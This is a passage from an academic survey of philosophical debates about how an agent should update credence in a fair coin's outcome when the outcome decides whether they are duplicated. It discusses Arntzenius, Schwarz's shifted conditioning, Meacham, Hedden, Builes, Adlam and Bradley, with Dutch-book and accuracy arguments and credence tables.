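The rise to 2/3 is harder to accept in a variant where Tuesday is much further away than Monday, so that Fred's successor on Monday can toss the coin himself. He knows that he is on Monday, because nobody on Tuesday gets to toss it. Shifted conditioning therefore gives him credence 2/3 that a fair coin he is about to toss will land heads. Elga's argument for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty relied on the premise that credence in heads should be 1/2 in such a case. Schwarz accepts the result as a neglected way for rational credence to differ from known chance. It is still a considerable problem for the view, because a technician standing beside Fred, with the same information about the coin, should surely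 give heads 1/2.

Schwarz's blog post *The broken duplication machine* (2015) describes a similar disagreement. Fred buys a duplication machine from a batch in which half are broken. A working machine sends out one copy on the left and another on the right, while a broken one sends Fred out unduplicated on a side he can't predict. Fred finds himself on the left. By shifted conditioning, he should remain 1/2 confident that the machine works, but Ted, who was watching the left-hand exit, should move to 2/3. They can share everything they know and still disagree. Schwarz grants that Fred's evidence, considered apart from his earlier beliefs, supports 2/3, so Fred's only reason for staying at 1/2 is the credence he had before he entered the machine.

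### Bets before and after fission

Schwarz defends shifted conditioning with the usual arguments for ordinary conditionalization. It produces the later credences with the least expected inaccuracy, as judged by the agent's earlier credences. It also protects the agent from a Dutch book spread over time. Any bet the agent would accept after learning E is equivalent to a bet, conditional on E, that they would accept now. So if bets made at different times guaranteed a loss, a set of bets all made now would too, which is impossible if the agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

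This proof follows one line of successors at a time. But a bookmaker can exploit the rule if we add up all the successors' winnings. Before the toss, the bookmaker offers Fred a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $9 on heads. Afterwards, the bookmaker offers each successor a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. At credence 1/2, each bet has an expected gain of 50 cents. If the coin lands heads, the total is −$9 + $8 = −$1. If it lands tails, two successors take the second bet and the total is $10 − $7 − $7 = −$4.

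Schwarz replies with a case without fission. Three people, A, B and C, each care only about their own money. A accepts the first bet, and B and C accept the second. The bookmaker then defines a "group" of A and either B or C if the coin lands heads, and of all three if it lands tails. The group is certain to lose $1 or $4, but none of the three has reasoned badly.

The reply works if each of Fred's successors cares only about his own money. If they care about their joint total instead, a successor with credence 1/2 has good reason to refuse the second bet. Both will make the same choice, so accepting means winning $8 on heads but losing a total of $14 on tails. Meacham had made a similar point about Sleeping Beauty, that when a bet pays out twice on tails, someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely should already accept odds of two to one.

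The method of counting matters just as much for an agent whose credence in heads moves to 1/3. Before the toss, this agent would accept a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $9 on tails. Afterwards, they would accept one that wins $6 on tails and loses $11 on heads. Counting only one successor's bets gives a guaranteed loss, of $1 on heads or $3 on tails. Counting both successors' later bets turns the tails result into a gain of $3. The bets therefore can't show which credence is right until we decide whose gains and losses to count. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, still found it "not entirely clear" how to count the profits and losses when one person has become many.

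### Whether the copy is a successor

Fred's two successors have equal claims to being Fred, since the machine destroys his body and builds both of theirs from new matter. In Arntzenius's case, the original agent stays on Earth while Brahma makes someone else on another planet. It is not obvious that the agent should move any credence to being that other person.

Meacham leaves open what makes one centred world the successor of another, but is drawn to two answers. One is personal identity, which would presumably rule out the person on Twin Earth. The other is "psychological progression", meaning that the later state of mind follows naturally from the earlier one. On that view the copy seems to be as much a successor as the original, since their states of mind are the same.

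Schwarz counts the products of fission as successors, whether or not they are the same person as the original, but does not count a duplicate built elsewhere. Suppose you sit in your kitchen while a machine scans the room and prints a perfect copy of it, with you inside. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the original, and that Elga's Dr. Evil should too. You knew the copy was coming, and never thought its existence would give you reason to doubt who you were.

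Schwarz admits that excluding the copy is "not obvious", and makes it more plausible by changing how the builders work. They make many copies of somebody else's brain and alter them at random until one happens to match the agent's, so the beliefs in that brain did not develop from the agent's own. The case for excluding the copy is weaker if Brahma makes it by reproducing the agent's mind, because its beliefs then come from the agent's.

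How the tails credence is divided between Earth and Twin Earth affects what the agent should think after learning where they are. If a share s goes to Earth and the rest to Twin Earth, shifted conditioning gives heads a credence of 1/2 after the toss and 1/(1 + s) after the agent learns they are on Earth. With equal shares, the second value is 2/3. If only the original counts as a successor, s is 1, and learning the location changes nothing because the original was already certain of being on Earth. The original's credences about the coin then obey Conditionalization and Reflection.

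This view has trouble with the copy, who has the same apparent memories as the original. The rules as stated don't cover someone without a predecessor, and if the copy reasons as the original does, the copy will be wrongly certain of being on Earth. Meacham suggests an extension for agents who can't tell whether they had earlier beliefs. Such an agent may give some credence α to being newly made, and must divide the rest as the ordinary rule requires. In Arntzenius's case, the agent gives (1 − α)/2 to each of the two Earth possibilities and α to Twin Earth. The indifference principle then makes α equal to 1/3, which leads back to Arntzenius's answer. Excluding the copy from the successors therefore yields 1/2 only if the original may rely on a history that they can't distinguish from the copy's false one.

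The following credences in heads assume that both people after tails are successors with equal shares:

| View | After copying | After learning one is on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Meacham (2008) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Meacham's local rule (2010) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Schwarz | 1/2 | 2/3 |

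## Whether the two rules bind a copied agent at all

The rival rules keep credence in heads at 1/2 by requiring what the agent believes after the toss to depend on what they believed before it. Someone who may be a copy is not obviously bound by this requirement. If they are not, they can move to 1/3 without breaking either rule.

### Restricting the rules

In *Stopping to Reflect*, an early reply to Arntzenius, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) argued that neither Conditionalization nor Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent. They consider someone whose information only accumulates, and who conditionalizes between now and some later moment, but who cannot be sure when that moment has come. In probability theory, such a moment is not a "stopping time". The moment a kettle boils is a stopping time for someone watching it, because they can see it happen, but the moment ten minutes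 earlier is not, because they cannot be sure then when the kettle will boil.

In Arntzenius's prisoner case, a guard will switch off the light at midnight if a coin landed heads and leave it on if it landed tails. At half past eleven the light is on either way, but without a clock the prisoner can't rule out that midnight has passed, so seeing the light makes them more confident of tails than they were at six o'clock. They could have foreseen this change at six, so Reflection fails.

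The diagnosis doesn't apply to duplication. The copied agent knows that the time of the toss has passed, and is unsure only of where they are. Their information also doesn't simply accumulate, since they used to be certain they were on Earth and no longer are. If we count only their information about what the world is like, it neither grows nor shrinks, and conditionalizing leaves their credence at 1/2. But Arntzenius asks why they should conditionalize.

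McCutcheon (2012), in *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping*, also defends conditionalization against Arntzenius's paper. Of the three faults in that title, identity failure seems to fit duplication best. Conditionalization relates one person's credences at two times, and the copy is arguably a different person from the agent who waited for the toss. This could exempt the copy from the rule, but it is hard to see how it could exempt anyone else. If the coin lands heads, there is no copy, and the person on Earth is certainly the one who was waiting, so the rule applies to them. On Arntzenius's view, they should still break it.

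Darren Bradley defends a weakened form of the Relevance-Limiting Thesis in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007). On this version, gaining or losing a self-locating belief should not change one's opinion about the world if one was never uncertain about that belief. For example, passengers on a rollercoaster who can see the top of the loop ahead learn nothing about the world by arriving there. Bradley agrees with Arntzenius that the prisoner should become more confident of tails, but argues that the prisoner has learned something about the world and conditionalizes on it in the usual way. In *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (2011), Bradley tries to answer two counterexamples, the Prisoner and Sleeping Beauty.

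The "Duplication" chapter of the 2007 dissertation defends Elga's verdict about Al, whom researchers copy whichever way the coin lands, and Arntzenius can accept that verdict. Bradley's thesis would presumably keep Arntzenius's own agent at 1/2 as well, because the agent loses only the certainty of being on Earth and always knew they would lose it. But Arntzenius disputes whether the thesis holds when the coin determines the number of candidates.

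Bradley also concedes that conditionalization needs modifying when an agent divides and one of the successors then learns something new. The agent could not have expressed that evidence before dividing. Before the toss, Arntzenius's agent already knows "I am on Earth." After Vishnu's announcement, the same words identify which of the possible later people they are, and they had no earlier conditional credence that took this into account.

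Reflection is easier to restrict. Briggs (2009) proposed in *Distorted Reflection* that an agent should obey it only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. An agent who expects to move to 1/3 expects not to conditionalize, so this qualified rule doesn't apply to them. Their violation of Reflection then needs no separate justification, but whether they are rational still depends on whether they may stop conditionalizing.

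Adopting most of these restrictions means conceding Arntzenius's main point, that the two rules are not general requirements of rationality. A restriction would be a better answer if the reason for having the rule also no longer applied in the excluded cases. That is plausible for the prisoner, who can't tell when the later moment has arrived, but less plausible for the copied agent, who knows the time and remembers how confident they were about a coin whose result is the same for everyone. Restricting the rules also leaves open how confident the copied agent should be, since a rule that doesn't apply to them supports neither 1/2 nor 1/3.

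### Whether earlier beliefs bind later ones

Arntzenius's step from scenario 4 to scenario 5 assumes that present evidence alone determines what the agent should believe. If people should instead update from their earlier credences, the agent who heard the story before the toss can keep a credence of 1/2, while the agent who first heard it afterwards, and so has no earlier credence about this coin, has a credence of 1/3.

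Meacham argues that a similar assumption about the past lies behind the Shangri La puzzle. Arntzenius thinks the traveller who came by the mountains should give up their certainty of heads because they can no longer tell whether they ever had it, and we can't require people to respect information they don't have. This persuades an internalist, who judges people only by what they can now access. Someone who regards conditionalization as a kind of coherence between beliefs at different times has no reason to care whether the traveller can still access the earlier ones. Meacham adds that making the earlier credences inaccessible produces a similar counterexample to any rule that links credences across time.

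For those who share the internalist intuition, Meacham offers a substitute rule:

cr_e(a) = the sum, over all i, of cr_e(my earlier credences were p_i) × p_i(a given e).

The agent works out what conditionalization would recommend for each set of credences they may have had, and weights each recommendation by how likely they now think it is that they had those credences. In Shangri La, this requires only that the traveller's credence in heads equal their credence in having been certain of heads. Since the traveller was certain of heads if and only if the coin landed heads, any credence in heads meets this requirement. To get 1/2, the traveller has to appeal to something else, such as the coin's known chance of landing heads.

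The copied agent, by contrast, remembers having credence 1/2 in heads, and Meacham notes that internalism and conditionalization don't conflict when people know their earlier credences. If the copy counts as a successor, this memory is correct whether the agent is the original or the copy. Applying the same substitution to shifted conditioning, Schwarz gets 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty but still 1/2 for Fred. Beauty can't tell whether her last credences date from Sunday or Monday, but Fred knows what his were. The argument from inaccessible memories therefore weakens the Shangri La case but doesn't explain why a copied agent should abandon credence 1/2.

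Access becomes a problem again if the copy is a new person with no earlier beliefs. Meacham considers telling anyone who might be such a copy to ignore that possibility. If they have a past, they will have updated correctly, and if they don't, they will have broken no rule because they had no beliefs to update. In Arntzenius's case, this would keep credence in heads at 1/2 and make both people certain that they are on Earth if the coin lands tails. Meacham prefers to let them give some credence to being newly made, which seems right when their evidence fits that possibility equally well.

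In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that a person's earlier beliefs bind their later ones, even when they remember them. On his view, what a person should believe now doesn't depend directly on what they believed at other times, and they should treat their own past and future beliefs as they treat other people's. The past matters only through its effects on their present state of mind. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day, and a conference full of physicists who each favour a different one. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden explains this by saying that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day and so should have the same beliefs. This explains Frank's mistake without any rule linking his morning beliefs to his afternoon ones.

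Hedden also argues from a case of copying, in which a machine vaporizes a woman called Pre in New York and builds two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is Pre, but nobody has to settle that to decide what Lefty should believe after receiving new evidence. Under Conditionalization, however, the answer matters, because Pre's credences constrain Lefty's only if Lefty is Pre.

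Meacham's successor relation avoids relying on personal identity, but Hedden has two objections to it. The technical one is that if succession is a matter of psychological continuity, it comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how an earlier person's credences could constrain a later person's to a matching degree. Schwarz's transition probabilities help a little, since they can give one successor a larger share than another, but they don't show how a single successor could be only partly constrained.

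Hedden also objects that continuity with an earlier person is not evidence about the matter in question, so it is unclear why it should affect what one believes. Schwarz suggests an answer: a good designer of intelligent amoebae that regularly divide would let the new amoebae use the information the old one had collected, whether or not either of them is the same amoeba as the old one. This is a good reason to pass on information, but all that Arntzenius's agent knew about the coin before the toss was that it was fair, and the agent of scenario 4 knows that too. If the two should have different beliefs, the reason can't be that one of them has inherited more information.

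Hedden's principles therefore support Arntzenius's step from scenario 4 to scenario 5. They don't show that 1/3 is the right credence in scenario 4, and Builes argues in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that they favour 1/2. He uses a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which Beauty wakes on Monday and, if a coin tossed that night lands tails, a perfect duplicate of her wakes on Tuesday. Suppose Beauty wants her credence h in heads to be as accurate as possible. One common measure of error is the squared distance between h and the truth, which is (1 − h)² if the coin lands heads and h² if it lands tails.

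If Beauty adds up her errors at every waking, her expected total error is ½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²), which is lowest when h, her credence in heads, is 1/3. If she averages the errors within each world, her expected error is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. Builes points out that a person who minimizes their own total error gets 1/3 when both tails wakings are theirs, but 1/2 when one belongs to a duplicate. The answer then depends on personal identity, which Hedden's approach does not allow. Averaging gives 1/2 in both cases and leads to the same updating procedure as Meacham's 2008 rule, so credence in heads also stays at 1/2 when the agent learns their location.

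This argument needs more than time-slice rationality. Adding up the errors of every candidate would be just as impartial, and it gives 1/3 both times. Builes excludes this method by holding that a person at a moment should care only about their own accuracy at that moment. But the averaging calculation still weights heads by 1/2, the chance of the coin. An agent who already has credence 1/3 in heads would expect an error of ⅓(1 − h)² + ⅔h², which is lowest when h = 1/3. The calculation always returns the weight given to heads, so it supports 1/2 only if the chance of the coin should still guide the agent after copying.

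Conditionalization can survive in another form if each momentary person starts from a fixed set of prior credences over all possible person-moments. They conditionalize these priors on everything they now know, including what they remember, instead of updating the credences they had a moment ago. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person has one moment before the toss and one after it. Here are two possible sets of priors:

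| Person-moment | Equal priors | Original and copy share |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, before the toss | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Heads, after the toss, on Earth | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Tails, before the toss | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Tails, after the toss, on Earth | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Tails, after the toss, on Twin Earth | 1/5 | 1/8 |

Both sets of priors give heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss. The equal priors give heads 1/3 after the toss and 1/2 once the agent learns they are on Earth, which matches Arntzenius's view. The shared priors give 1/2 after the toss and 2/3 once the agent learns they are on Earth, which matches Schwarz's view. An agent with either set can claim to be conditionalizing, so the disagreement is now about the priors. But conditionalizing these priors is different from the rule Arntzenius attacked, which derives new credences from old ones.

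Schwarz tests whether old credences matter with a case that has no coin. Fred knows that the universe contains two planets that have so far been perfect duplicates, and he gives credence 1/2 to being on each. The person in his position is about to undergo fission on only one of the planets. Afterwards Fred could be any of three people, and his evidence is neutral among them. Equal shares would give each possibility 1/3, raising his credence that he is on the planet with fission from 1/2 to 2/3. Schwarz objects that Fred could foresee this rise, although he never changes planet. Shifted conditioning gives 1/4 to each product of fission and 1/2 to the person on the other planet.

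Schwarz infers that perfectly rational people with the same priors and the same evidence can disagree. Someone who applied equal priors directly to Fred's evidence would assign probability 1/3 to each place, while Fred would not. Hedden has to reject Schwarz's conclusion, and can reply that a foreseeable change of opinion is a fault only if earlier opinions have authority over later ones.

Both answers look worse when the process is repeated. After ten rounds in which everyone on the first planet splits in two, that planet has 1,024 people and the second still has one. If each person divides their credence equally among all the candidates, the person on the second planet, to whom nothing has happened, is more than 99.9 per cent confident of being on the first. Under Schwarz's rule, all 1,025 people remain undecided between the two planets, although 1,024 of them would be right to guess the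 first.

This headcount supports equal shares between the planets, because all the people exist. It doesn't transfer directly to Arntzenius's coin. Heads would leave one person with the agent's memories and tails would leave two, so no single toss produces all three. Someone could therefore divide their credence equally among people in the same world and still keep a credence of 1/2 in heads.

### Whether any credence is required

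Emily Adlam distinguishes uncertainty about what the world is like from uncertainty about where one is within it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives the example of someone who wakes without an alarm and doesn't know the time. This uncertainty is only "superficially" self-locating, because in each possible world they wake at exactly one time that morning. Each candidate time belongs to a different world, so ordinary evidence, such as how long they usually sleep, can help them decide between worlds.

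As an example of the pure kind, Adlam imagines in *Questioning Self-Location* that researchers make seven duplicates of a sleeping person, dye each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow and destroy the original body. Until they find a mirror, the duplicates don't know their own hair colour. They may know everything about what the world is like, including that it contains one duplicate with each colour. Adlam argues that no principle of rationality fixes credences in such cases, so the duplicates aren't required even to give each colour a credence of 1/7.

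Arntzenius's case contains both kinds of uncertainty. How the coin landed is a question about the world, while whether the agent is on Earth or Twin Earth, given tails, is a purely self-locating question. Adlam's thesis concerns only the self-locating question, so any conclusion about the coin requires a further inference.

The agent's credence in heads depends on which question they answer first. If they start with the coin, their credence in heads stays at 1/2, however they divide the other 1/2 between tails on Earth and being the copy. If they start with their credence c in being the copy, and treat heads on Earth and tails on Earth as equally likely, their credence in heads is (1 − c)/2. If nothing fixes c, this can be anything from 1/2 down to 0, so 1/3 is not required. Letting one's opinion of a fair coin depend on an arbitrary choice of c also seems a poor policy.

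Schwarz's view has the same difficulty later, when the agent learns that they are on Earth. Credence in heads then becomes 1/(1 + s), where s is the share of their credence in tails that the agent had assigned to being on Earth. If s is arbitrary, so is the result, which can be anything from 1/2 to 1. Meacham's 2008 rule avoids this because it keeps credence in heads at 1/2 whatever s is.

Adlam's thesis doesn't restore Conditionalization and Reflection as requirements, because Arntzenius needs only the claim that an agent may move to 1/3. If every value of c is permissible, then so is 1/3, unless the agent has to fix their credence about the coin first. The thesis would support the rules better if it meant that the agent should have no credence at all about which person they are, since there would then be no value of c to affect their credence about the coin.

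The agent might also have a vague credence in heads. Bradley reports that Weatherson defended this possibility for Al with an example about horses. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She then hears that Mack's horse won, so "the die landed on 2" and "horse 2 won" must now be true or false together. Weatherson thinks that her opinion about the die should become as vague as her opinion about the horse. Bradley thinks that her credence that horse 2 won should become 1/6. If there were instead two horses, and Mack used a coin with a 99 per cent chance of picking the first, Jane should surely become very confident that the first horse won when she hears that Mack's horse won.

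Bradley has the stronger argument, and the same reasoning suggests that the copied agent should keep credence 1/2 in heads for a coin they know to be fair, even with no opinion about where they are. If Weatherson is right, and the agent also keeps heads on Earth and tails on Earth equally likely, their credence in heads could become vague from 0 to 1/2. That would technically satisfy General Reflection, which requires only that the earlier 1/2 lie within the later range. But 1/2 is the upper limit of that range, and the agent can include it only by treating certainty that they are not the copy as a reasonable opinion.
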